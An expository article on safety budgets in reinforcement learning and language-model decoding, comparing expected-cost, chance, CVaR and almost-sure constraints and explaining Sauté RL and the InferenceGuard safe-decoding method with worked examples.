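# Safety budgets and almost-sure safety in reinforcement learning and language-model decoding

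## Background: constrained decision-making and text generation

A limit on average harm still permits some very harmful outcomes if enough harmless ones balance them out. Safety-budget methods try to keep every outcome within the limit, whether it is one run of a robot or one answer from a language model.

The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the consequences of its actions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) gave simulated machines a fixed allowance of unsafe behaviour for each run and let the controller observe how much remained. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, steers a model's choice of words without changing the model itself. Both papers aim for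 behaviour that is "almost surely" safe, a term from probability theory meaning "with probability one".

### Markov decision processes

Take a delivery cart that has to cross a warehouse. At each step the cart is in some *state* (its position, plus whatever its sensors report) and takes an *action* (go forward, turn, stop). The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, written $\pi$. A policy may be random, in which case it assigns each action a probability. Each step also has a *task cost*, a number that is low when the job is going well. Let it be 1 per step for the cart, so that slow routes cost more. (Much of the literature maximises a reward instead. A reward is a cost with the sign flipped, and papers on this subject switch between the two.)

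A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the task cost $c(s,a)$, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action; how the cart got there makes no difference. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later costs, so that a cost at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a five-step route costs about 4.1 instead of 5, and a twelve-step route about 7.2 instead of 12. The problem is then to find the policy with the lowest expected total:

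$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the chance in the policy and in the world.

Most algorithms for this problem rest on the Bellman equation. Write $V^*(s)$ for the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve starting from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big( c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V^*(s')] \Big)$$

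where $s'$ is the next state. The best total from here is the cost of the best next action plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. Under mild assumptions it follows that an optimal policy needs only the current state and can ignore the history. An algorithm can therefore learn one number per state and compare actions by it, which is far easier than planning whole routes.

### Adding a safety budget

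Suppose the cart has two routes. The short one takes five steps through an aisle where people sometimes work, and the long one takes twelve steps around it. At each step, the cart incurs a *safety cost* of 1 for every person within a metre of it. The aisle is empty on nine days in ten. On the tenth day, four people are within a metre of the cart at every step, so the short route has a safety cost of 20. The short route's average safety cost is therefore 2 a day, and the long route's is 0.

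A *constrained* Markov decision process adds to the MDP a safety cost $l(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a *safety budget* $d$:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $\gamma_l$ is a separate discount factor for safety costs, set to 1 in the warehouse example for simplicity. The condition on the right is an *expected-cost constraint*, which keeps the average total safety cost within the budget.

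With a budget of 2, the cart may take the short route every day, because the average cost is exactly 2. But on one day in ten the cost is 20, ten times the budget. Tightening the budget to 1 makes such days less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. A policy that picks between the two routes by coin toss each morning averages 1, which satisfies the constraint, and it still incurs a cost of 20 on one day in twenty.

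Recent papers on constrained control criticize budgets that limit only expected cost. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that such a budget lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, and lets low costs early in a run offset high costs later. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy can meet the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which keeping to the lane "on average" could be catastrophic.

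### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method multiplies the safety cost by a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrangian multiplier*, and adds the result to the task cost:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{task cost}] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{safety cost}] - d\big)$$

If a policy is over budget on average, the inner maximum is infinite, and if it is within budget, the maximum is its task cost, so the minimum is reached by the policy with the lowest task cost among those that keep the average within $d$. In practice, an algorithm searches for the right $\lambda$ during training, raising it whenever the measured average exceeds the budget and lowering it whenever the average falls below. In the warehouse (without discounting), the short route has a total cost of $5 + 2\lambda$ and the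 long one 12, so the preference flips at $\lambda = 3.5$. With a budget of 1, $\lambda$ may well keep crossing that point, because the cart goes over budget on the short route, which pushes $\lambda$ up until the cart switches to the long route, where it is under budget and $\lambda$ falls again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the standard update as a controller that only accumulates past violations, and adds terms for the size of the current violation and for its growth, which damp the oscillation and limit overshoot. That makes training steadier, but the method still controls only an average, so a route with a safety cost of 2 every day and a route with a safety cost of 20 one day in ten receive the same average penalty at every value of $\lambda$.

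Sootla and colleagues also point out that the usual policy takes only the ordinary state as its input, so the cart acts the same way whether it has spent none of its budget or nearly all of it. It is also unclear what would replace the Bellman equation under the constraint, and therefore whether a policy of that form can be optimal. To address this, they add the remaining budget to the state.

### Text generation as a decision process

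A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A *decoding* procedure then chooses one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it chooses a special token that marks the end.

Ji and colleagues describe this as a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $s_t = \{x, y_{<t}\}$. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the policy is the rule for choosing it. The transition appends the token:

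$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus y_t$$

Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same longer text, so this step is deterministic. On this description, the only randomness in text generation is in the choice of tokens, whereas in the warehouse a crowd can appear in the aisle whatever the cart does. A program can also write a continuation, inspect it, discard it and try another before the user sees anything, while the cart cannot undo entering an aisle.

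Ji and colleagues set the task cost to zero until the end token appears, then score the whole response. They assume that the safety cost can apply to a partial response, so that the decoder can detect an unsafe response before it is complete. The budget $d$ covers one response. The *base model*, the language model whose decoding the method steers, keeps its original weights throughout.

### Reward models and cost models

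Helpfulness and harm in a text can't be measured directly, so researchers train models to score them. A *reward model* scores how helpful a text is, and a *cost model* scores how harmful it is. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model of each kind on human judgements, and the InferenceGuard experiments use their cost model.

Their annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

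The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are its scores for two answers, the training treats

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

as the probability that a person prefers $A$, and adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Only differences matter in this formula: add 100 to every score and nothing changes. That is fine for picking the better of two answers, but a safety limit needs a fixed point to measure from. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as on the rankings, pushing the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

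With these scores, they could state their goal of maximising the expected reward while keeping the cost of *every* response to every prompt at or below zero. They wrote that guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, so they replaced this condition with one on the expected cost. They then fine-tuned a language model by the Lagrangian method, updating the multiplier from a moving average of the cost model's scores. To reduce the share of harmful responses, they lowered the threshold for that average from 0 in the first of three training rounds to −3 in the other two. A lower threshold requires a lower average cost but does not limit the cost of any single response.

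The averaged form has become the standard way to write the problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both use it to describe Safe RLHF. InferenceGuard returns to a limit on each response, now on the total cost over its tokens. Ji and colleagues avoid the Lagrangian method because it generally requires gradients through the language model, which means retraining, and because it depends on a multiplier that someone has to tune.

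### Best-of-N and block-wise beam search

Without retraining, a method can only search among the texts that the base model can already write. The simplest search is *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ complete responses to the prompt, scores each one, and returns the response with the best score. It works with any scoring rule, including one that combines reward and safety cost. However, it wastes computation because it discards all but one of the $N$ responses and finishes every response before scoring it, even one that turns harmful in its first sentence.

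*Block-wise beam search* scores responses while they are being generated. It samples $N$ continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the $K$ with the best scores, samples new continuations from those, and repeats until the responses are complete. In one setting that Ji and colleagues tested, $N$ is 128, $K$ is 32, and each block has 32 tokens, so a 128-token response takes four rounds. Because the base model generates every block, the text tends to stay close to what the model would have produced without the search. The method's weakness is that it relies on scores for unfinished text. A first block can look harmless but lead almost inevitably to a harmful second one, and if all the surviving candidates share that opening, the search has no better candidate to continue from. InferenceGuard builds on this kind of search.

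### Chronology

The constrained MDP is much older than either method, and its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Sootla and colleagues trace the idea of moving a constraint into the state to classical control theory, citing a 2005 paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski. They presented their reinforcement learning version, Sauté RL, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. Safe RLHF followed in October 2023. The InferenceGuard preprint appeared in February 2025, and Jun Wang and Haitham Bou Ammar worked on both it and Sauté RL. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026 under a slightly longer title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

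## What "safe with probability one" requires, compared with weaker constraints

The total safety cost $C$ of one run or response is random, because two responses to the same prompt can differ. A constraint can limit the mean of $C$, as in the previous section, or it can limit how often $C$ exceeds the budget, how bad the worst cases are, or the highest value $C$ can take.

### Four constraints on the total safety cost

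In this notation, the expected-cost constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost goes over budget:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The driver cares about how often the car gets stranded, and average consumption is a poor guide to that. The chance constraint does not measure how far a bad case goes over budget, so with a budget of 10, costs of 11 and 11,000 count the same.

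*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does take account of it. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ it is the mean of the worst 5%. The constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \left( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big] \right) \le d$$

The variable $\nu$ is a trial cut-off between ordinary cases and bad ones. The expectation measures how far costs exceed the cut-off on average, and the factor in front (20, for $\alpha = 0.95$) turns an average over all cases into an average over the bad ones. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the mean cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it rises towards the highest cost that can occur.

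The *almost-sure constraint* allows no overspending:

$$P(C \le d) = 1$$

Two policies answer questions under a safety budget of 10. Policy A has a safety cost of 0 in 95% of responses and 100 in the other 5%. Policy B has a safety cost of 9 in every response.

| Constraint, with $d = 10$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5, passes | 9, passes |
| Chance of overspending, at most 5% | 5%, passes | 0%, passes |
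| Mean of the worst 5% | 100, fails | 9, passes |
| Almost sure | fails | passes |

A has the lower mean and is just within the chance constraint, but one response in twenty uses ten times the budget. The choice of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ can also change the result. A chance constraint of 1% would rule A out, while a CVaR constraint on the worse half of all responses would allow it, since their mean is exactly 10.

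A policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint also satisfies the other three, at any $\delta$ and $\alpha$. A policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint at 95% also satisfies the expected-cost constraint and the 5% chance constraint. Neither of those two constraints implies the other. If 4% of responses cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the policy passes the 5% chance constraint, but its mean cost of 40 is over budget. If 40% of responses cost 20 and the rest cost nothing, the mean of 8 is within budget, but the policy fails the chance constraint because 40% of responses are over budget.

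A tight enough limit on the mean does enforce a chance constraint, because costs are never negative. By Markov's inequality, $P(C > d) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$, so a mean of at most 0.5 guarantees that no more than 5% of responses exceed 10. But this limit also rules out policy B, which never exceeds 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar argument for robots. It sets the costs so that, without discounting, the average number of unsafe steps per run can't exceed $\delta$, so at most a share $\delta$ of runs can contain an unsafe step. The paper notes that the two constraints are not equivalent. With $\delta = 0.05$, a robot that enters an unsafe area in 4% of its runs and stays there for ten steps meets the chance constraint, but it averages 0.4 unsafe steps per run, which violates the limit on the mean.

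No positive limit on the mean enforces the almost-sure constraint, because overspending can always be rare enough to fit within it.

### What the probability ranges over

If Policy A exceeds its safety budget in 5% of responses, every prompt might have a 5% chance of a bad response, or 5% of prompts might get a bad response every time. A 5% chance constraint over all responses does not distinguish between these cases.

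What a safety constraint requires depends on which sources of randomness its probability covers. In the definitions that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the probability is over whole sequences of states and actions, so it covers randomness in both the policy and the environment. It also covers the initial state, which is drawn from a distribution. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, instead fix the initial state and require that the total damage from that state stay within its limit with probability one.

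For a language model the initial state is the prompt, and Ji and colleagues take their expectations over the sampling of tokens alone. Whether to average over prompts as well makes a large difference to an expected-cost constraint, because harmless answers to easy questions can then pay for harmful answers to hard ones. (Sootla and colleagues observed the equivalent in a simulated double pendulum, where policies that were safe on average took their risks from some starting positions and not from others.)

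Averaging over prompts barely weakens the almost-sure constraint. If the probability of staying within budget is one over a collection of prompts, it must be one for each prompt that has any chance of being drawn, since a single exception would pull the average below one. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that have no chance of being drawn, so a guarantee over ordinary questions doesn't extend to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, unless the collection includes it. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

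Some papers attach a probability to the learning process instead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its method selects for execution keeps the *expected* cost within budget. That probability covers the randomness of learning and of sampling models of the environment. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee that every run stays within $d$. Guarantees also differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues list Sauté RL among the methods that guarantee safety only after training has converged, so its "probability one" applies only to the finished policy.

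### "One" and "approaching one"

Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", and they repeat this definition in the statement of their safety theorem. But "almost surely" means with probability exactly one, which is a property of a single policy. A probability approaches one only along a series of policies, as some quantity grows, and every policy in the series may fall short of one.

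Suppose a best-of-N decoder returns a response within budget whenever it samples one, and each sample for some prompt independently has a 5% chance of being over budget. The decoder fails only if all $N$ samples are over budget, which has probability $0.05^N$. That is 1 in 8,000 with three samples and 1 in 160,000 with four. The probability of a safe response approaches one as $N$ grows, but it is below one for every finite $N$. It approaches one more slowly on harder prompts. If each sample has a 90% chance of being over budget, three samples all fail 73% of the time, and a hundred all fail about once in 38,000 attempts.

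A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 is small, but it still means about 100 violations per million responses. It is also hard to detect, because a test of 3,000 responses would contain no violations about 74% of the time. A perfect score on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe with probability one.

"Almost surely" is weaker than "surely" because an event with probability zero can still be possible. A dart has probability zero of hitting any particular point on a board, yet it hits one. In continuous control problems, an almost surely safe policy can therefore still allow violations, but they don't affect how often violations occur. The distinction doesn't matter for text with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, because there are only finitely many responses. A decoder is then almost surely safe for a prompt exactly when every over-budget response has probability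 zero.

The InferenceGuard paper formally states the strict constraint, that the total safety cost must be at most $d$ almost surely. Its theorem concerns an ideal policy for a problem with an infinite penalty for exceeding that budget, which a later section discusses. "Probability one" accurately describes the safety of that ideal policy, but "approaching one" better describes what a search with a limited number of samples can offer.

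### Why ordinary sampling falls short

A language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $u_i$, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because $e^{u}$ is positive for every finite $u$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If any over-budget response exists, a decoder that samples directly from the softmax can therefore produce it and is not almost surely safe.

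The argument rules out safety with probability one but doesn't estimate the actual risk. A particular harmful response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of $10^{-300}$, which is negligible. On a real computer, the smallest values may round to zero. The practical risk is the total probability of all over-budget responses, which can be large. Fine-tuning can lower the scores of harmful tokens, which reduces this total but doesn't bring it to zero.

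Subtracting a finite penalty from the scores has the same limitation. When InferenceGuard finds no safe candidate, it lowers the scores of the tokens that appeared in the failed ones. This makes those tokens less likely to be sampled again at the same position but doesn't rule them out, although Ji and colleagues write that it "disables the possibility". Subtracting 10, for example, divides a token's odds by about 22,000. The distinction matters little here because the step is meant to make the search more varied, but such a penalty couldn't guarantee safety.

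To reach zero, a decoder has to exclude tokens outright. *Truncation* does this by fixing a set $\mathcal{A}$ of allowed tokens at each step, setting the probability of all others to zero, and rescaling the allowed ones to sum to one. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the common versions: top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches $p$. Because these rules select tokens by likelihood, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) observes, no threshold can remove a poor token and keep a good one that the model ranks below it. That paper is about text quality, but the point also applies to safety, because after a harmful request the harmful next word may well be the most likely one.

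*Masking* by safety cost excludes the right tokens, at least in principle. Castellano and colleagues work out what it has to exclude. For each action in each state they define a *minimal budget* $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest budget with which the agent can take that action and still be certain of finishing within its limit. They then prove that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget is almost surely safe exactly when it gives probability zero to every action whose minimal budget exceeds what remains. They count damage in whole units, 0 or 1 per step, and the minimal budget satisfies

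$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big( \text{damage}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big)$$

The calculation takes the worst possible next state, then the best action from that state. It depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how probable they are.

For text, the maximum disappears because each token leads to only one next state. Suppose a response has used 8 of its 10 units. A token with a safety cost of 3 must then have probability zero. So must a token with a safety cost of 1 if every continuation after it adds at least 2 more. This second case never arises if the decoder can end the response at any point with no added safety cost, although a response that stops mid-sentence is safe but not very useful. Masking is difficult in practice because computing the mask requires the safety cost of every candidate token in advance, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of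 tokens.

*Selection* avoids that drawback. The decoder samples from the softmax as usual, measures each response's safety cost, and returns only a response that is within budget. Over-budget responses still have a positive probability of being sampled, but the user never sees them. This guarantees safety with probability one only if the decoder has a fallback for when every candidate fails, such as a stored refusal whose safety cost is known to be within budget. If it returns the best failed candidate instead, the probability of safety only approaches one.

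### Is the strict constraint worth its price?

Sootla and colleagues justify the strict constraint by pointing to applications where one failure is a disaster, such as landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of safety may not be sufficient. An example from Castellano and colleagues suggests that a strict limit need not reduce average reward. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the run. With a strict limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit applies only to *average* damage, a policy that uses the same odds at every step can go left with probability 5/6. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its runs and 20 units in about 2% of them. Unlike the second policy, the strict one has to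 keep count of the damage so far.

Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints tend to lower the reward, and they recommend choosing a constraint by the level of safety the problem needs. The loss can be large, as in the warehouse example. If the cart can't leave the aisle halfway, the strict constraint rules out the short route for any budget below 20, because that route has one bad day in ten. The cart then takes the long route even on the nine days when the aisle is empty.

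The strict constraint also does not minimise total harm. Over 1,000 responses, policy A has a total safety cost of about 5,000 and policy B 9,000. Preferring B makes sense if one response with a cost of 100 is much worse than eleven with a cost of 9, as it would be if the first contained working instructions for a weapon and the others were merely rude. Where small harms add up, it is better to limit the mean cost.

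In some problems no policy can satisfy the strict constraint. Castellano and colleagues identify states in which every available action needs more than the whole budget, so an agent that starts in one of them has no safe policy. The minimal budget depends only on which outcomes are possible, so an accident with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one in two. If an engineer models the cart's steering errors with a normal distribution, errors of any size have some probability. The cart could then drift next to a person at every step of any route, including the long way round, so no route satisfies the constraint.

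Sootla and colleagues concede that almost-sure safety is a very strong criterion and can be "too restrictive", but say that using it is a design choice that depends on the application. That is a fair reply for the cart that loses seven steps a day, since its owner can decide whether protecting people in the aisle justifies the delay. It doesn't help when no policy is safe with probability one. The designer then has to raise the budget, accept a chance constraint with a stated $\delta$, or assume that steering errors never exceed some maximum. The guarantee from that last option holds only while the real errors stay within the assumed maximum.

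## The remaining safety budget as part of the state

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") adds the remaining budget to the state to keep every run within its budget. A learning algorithm can then treat the remaining budget like any other measurement, such as the cart's position.

### From one limit to a limit at every step

The safety budget limits the total cost of a run, which nobody knows until the run ends. Sootla and colleagues replace this limit with one on the running total:

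$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_l^k\, l(s_k,a_k) \le d \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

Requiring the running total to stay within $d$ at every step is equivalent to requiring only the final total to be within $d$, as long as safety costs are never negative. The running total then never decreases, so if the final total is within $d$, every earlier total was too. This argument applies to each run separately, so it also holds when the environment is random.

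If costs can be negative, a limit on the final total is no longer equivalent to a limit on the running total. With a budget of 10, a cost of 12 followed by a cost of −5 gives a final total of 7, which is within budget, but the running total was over the limit after the first step. Which limit is right depends on the problem. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the limit on the running total and use negative costs to represent refuelling. A car with 10 litres in its tank will be stranded on a stretch of road that takes 12 litres, even if there is a filling station at the far end. For harm, a limit on the final total alone would let later good behaviour offset damage already done.

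This matters for language models because the cost model from Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative scores. A method that subtracted these scores from the safety budget step by step would first have to set the negative ones to zero for the equivalence to hold.

### The update rule

The budget left after step $t$ is

$$w_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_l^k\, l(s_k,a_k)$$

Each step subtracts $\gamma_l^t\, l(s_t,a_t)$ from it, so with discounting the size of the deduction depends on the time as well as on the cost. Sootla and colleagues remove that dependence by rescaling. They define $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma_l^t$, the budget available before step $t$ measured in that step's own units, so that a cost of 1 at step $t$ uses up exactly 1 unit of $z_t$. Then

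$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

The next value of $z$ depends only on the current $z$, state and action, so $z$ has the Markov property that a state variable needs. Rescaling by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the run is within budget exactly as long as $z$ is at least zero. Once $z$ is negative, it stays negative.

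The table follows a run with a budget of 10 and safety costs of 2, 0, 5 and 4.

| Step | Safety cost | $z$ before the step, no discounting | $z$ before the step, $\gamma_l = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8.89 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9.88 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5.42 |
| End | | −1 | 1.58 |

Without discounting, the costs add up to 11, and the run exceeds its budget at the last step. With $\gamma_l = 0.9$, the discounted total is $2 + 0 + 4.05 + 2.92 = 8.97$, so the same run stays within budget.

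### Discounted harm

In the discounted column, $z$ rises from 8.89 to 9.88 during the zero-cost step, so a policy can regain budget by taking steps that do no harm. Twenty more such steps at the end of the run would raise $z$ from 1.58 to about 13, more than the original budget. A cost of 1 at every step leaves $z$ at 10 forever, since $(10-1)/0.9 = 10$, so a policy can do unlimited total harm and still be "almost surely safe" by this measure. The order of the costs also matters. The same four costs in the order 5, 4, 2, 0 have a discounted total of 10.22, which exceeds the budget of 10.

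Discounting makes sense for money, because a later payment is worth less today, but it is hard to justify for injuries or text. At $\gamma_l = 0.9$, a harmful token in position 100 would count for less than a thirty-thousandth of its cost. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves its chance constraints undiscounted because in many engineering applications future threats matter as much as present ones. Sootla and colleagues define the safety discount as strictly less than 1 but set it to 1 in all their Sauté experiments, which reduces the rule to $z_{t+1} = z_t - l(s_t,a_t)$.

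In their software they also divide $z$ by $d$, so that it starts at 1 and gives the share of the budget left. They write that this keeps the scaled value between 0 and 1. Without discounting, that is true until the budget runs out, but with $\gamma_l = 0.9$, one harmless step at the start would raise the value to 1.11.

### Why the policy needs the remaining budget

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two safe paths to its goal that cross inside a hazardous area. Suppose the robot has a safety budget of 10 and uses 1 for every step in the area. The first path has 2 steps in the area before the crossing and 7 after it, and the second has 7 before and 2 after. Either path uses 9, but if the robot reaches the crossing by the second path and leaves by the first, it uses 14.

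The robot can reach the crossing with either 8 or 3 units of its safety budget left, depending on its route. A policy that takes only the robot's position as input can't distinguish these cases, so the only exit it can safely take is the one that uses 2 units, even if the other, which uses 7, is much quicker. If the policy also takes the remaining budget $z$ as input, it can choose the 7-unit exit when 8 units remain and the 2-unit exit when 3 remain.

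McMahan and Zhu prove that policies which ignore past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best safe policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can either earn 1,000 at a cost of 10 or earn nothing at no cost. With a budget of 10, a policy that ignores the first cost must always decline the 1,000, while a policy that tracks it can accept when the first step costs 0, and so earns 500 on average. Increasing the 1,000 reward widens this gap without limit.

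Setting a smaller budget does not make up for leaving the remaining budget out of the state. McMahan and Zhu show that if a designer tightens an expected-cost budget until the resulting policy is safe, that policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best safe one.

Text generation is a special case because the state already contains every token written so far. A program with the cost model could recompute the remaining budget from the text, so $z$ adds no new information. But with $z$ as an input, a small network does not have to compute the accumulated cost.

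Since $d$ enters the problem only as the starting value of $z$, a designer can also train one policy on many budgets and choose the budget when deploying the policy. Simmer, the method in the paper on safe exploration, uses the same property during training. To reduce violations while the policy is still learning, it starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the intended one.

### The Bellman equation with a budget

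Sauté RL charges the ordinary task cost while $z$ is at least zero and an overspending penalty $n$ when it is negative, which the next section examines. For any finite penalty, Sootla and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation holds on the enlarged state:

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \min_a \Big( \tilde c_n(s,z,a) + \gamma_c\, \mathbb{E}\,[V_n^*(s',z')] \Big)$$

Here $\tilde c_n$ is the task cost with the penalty included, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount on task costs. An optimal policy therefore needs only $s$ and $z$, not the rest of the history, so standard algorithms can solve the problem with almost no changes. The implementation of Sauté RL is a wrapper around the simulated environment that appends $z$ to each observation and adjusts the cost.

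The proof makes three assumptions:

- The cost $\tilde c_n$ is bounded and never negative, and wherever it jumps, the lower value applies at the jump itself. It jumps at $z = 0$, where the ordinary task cost still applies, so the penalty must be at least as large as any task cost.
- The set of actions is compact. For a motor, this means a bounded range of settings that includes its endpoints. Any finite set, such as a vocabulary, also qualifies.
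- A small change in the state or action changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly.

Sootla and colleagues call these assumptions mild and say that Gaussian transitions with a continuous mean and variance satisfy the third. But $z$ is now part of the next state, so the safety cost must be continuous too. The warehouse cost isn't continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a person comes within a metre of the cart. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to that cost unless the warehouse is divided into grid squares. This is easy to fix by making the cost rise continuously from 0 to 1 over a few centimetres.

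With an infinite penalty the cost is no longer bounded, and the authors say that the Bellman equation then needs further assumptions. McMahan and Zhu avoid the penalty altogether in problems with finitely many states, actions and possible costs. They track the accumulated cost $\bar c$ and, at each step, allow only the actions that cannot take it over the budget $B$:

$$V_h(s,\bar c) = \max_{a\,:\,P(\bar c + c \le B) = 1} \Big( r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V_{h+1}(s',\bar c + c)] \Big)$$

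Here $h$ is the step, $r_h$ the expected reward and $c$ the cost of the action. A position with no allowed action gets a value of minus infinity, so the calculation also rules out earlier actions that might lead there. The resulting policy is deterministic and optimal among all policies that satisfy the constraint with probability one.

Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the table needs an entry for every total cost that can occur. In a test with random costs and only 15 steps, up to $2^{15}$ (about 33,000) totals were possible and the calculation took around a minute. When McMahan and Zhu rounded costs down to a coarser scale, they solved 100-step problems in about two seconds, with the total cost at most 10% over budget. Running the same algorithm with a slightly smaller budget keeps the total within the original limit but guarantees less reward.

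### What other methods add to the state

Sauté RL has a forerunner in control theory, a 2005 paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski. They consider a machine with known equations of motion and unknown disturbances within known bounds. The controller can use only a limited total effort, measured by the squared control signal added up over time. Daryin and Kurzhanski add a state variable that starts at this limit, falls as the controller uses effort, and must be at least zero at the end. Because a square is never negative, the variable never rises, so it must also be at least zero at every earlier time. Sauté RL applies the idea to random environments whose behaviour the agent has to learn.

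Chow and colleagues use conditional value at risk, the mean cost of the worst cases. According to Sootla and colleagues, the extra variable in Chow and colleagues' method follows the same update as $z$ but starts at $\nu$, the cut-off between ordinary and bad cases. If the variable is negative at the end of a run, the run has exceeded the cut-off, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the excess, scaled by a Lagrangian multiplier. The algorithm adjusts $\nu$ during training, so the variable doesn't measure how far the run is from breaking a fixed budget.

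Chow and colleagues derive a Bellman condition for the Lagrangian form of their problem, but Sootla and colleagues suggest that whether the condition holds for the original constrained problem may still be an open question.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add the multiplier to the state. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. If the weights on the three regions are fixed and unequal, the best policy favours one region too heavily. If they are equal, all policies score the same, so no fixed multiplier identifies the right behaviour. They instead train a policy that takes the multipliers as input, and they keep updating the multipliers while it runs. A region's multiplier rises as the agent falls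 behind its requirement there, until the policy switches to that region.

They prove that the requirements hold with probability one if some policy meets them with room to spare, rewards are bounded, and each stretch of the run gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. Sootla and colleagues compare this result to their own and argue that the Lagrangian machinery is unnecessary. But the theorem concerns the average over an endless run, so an agent could violate its requirement for the first million steps and still satisfy it in the limit. A budget for each run would not allow this.

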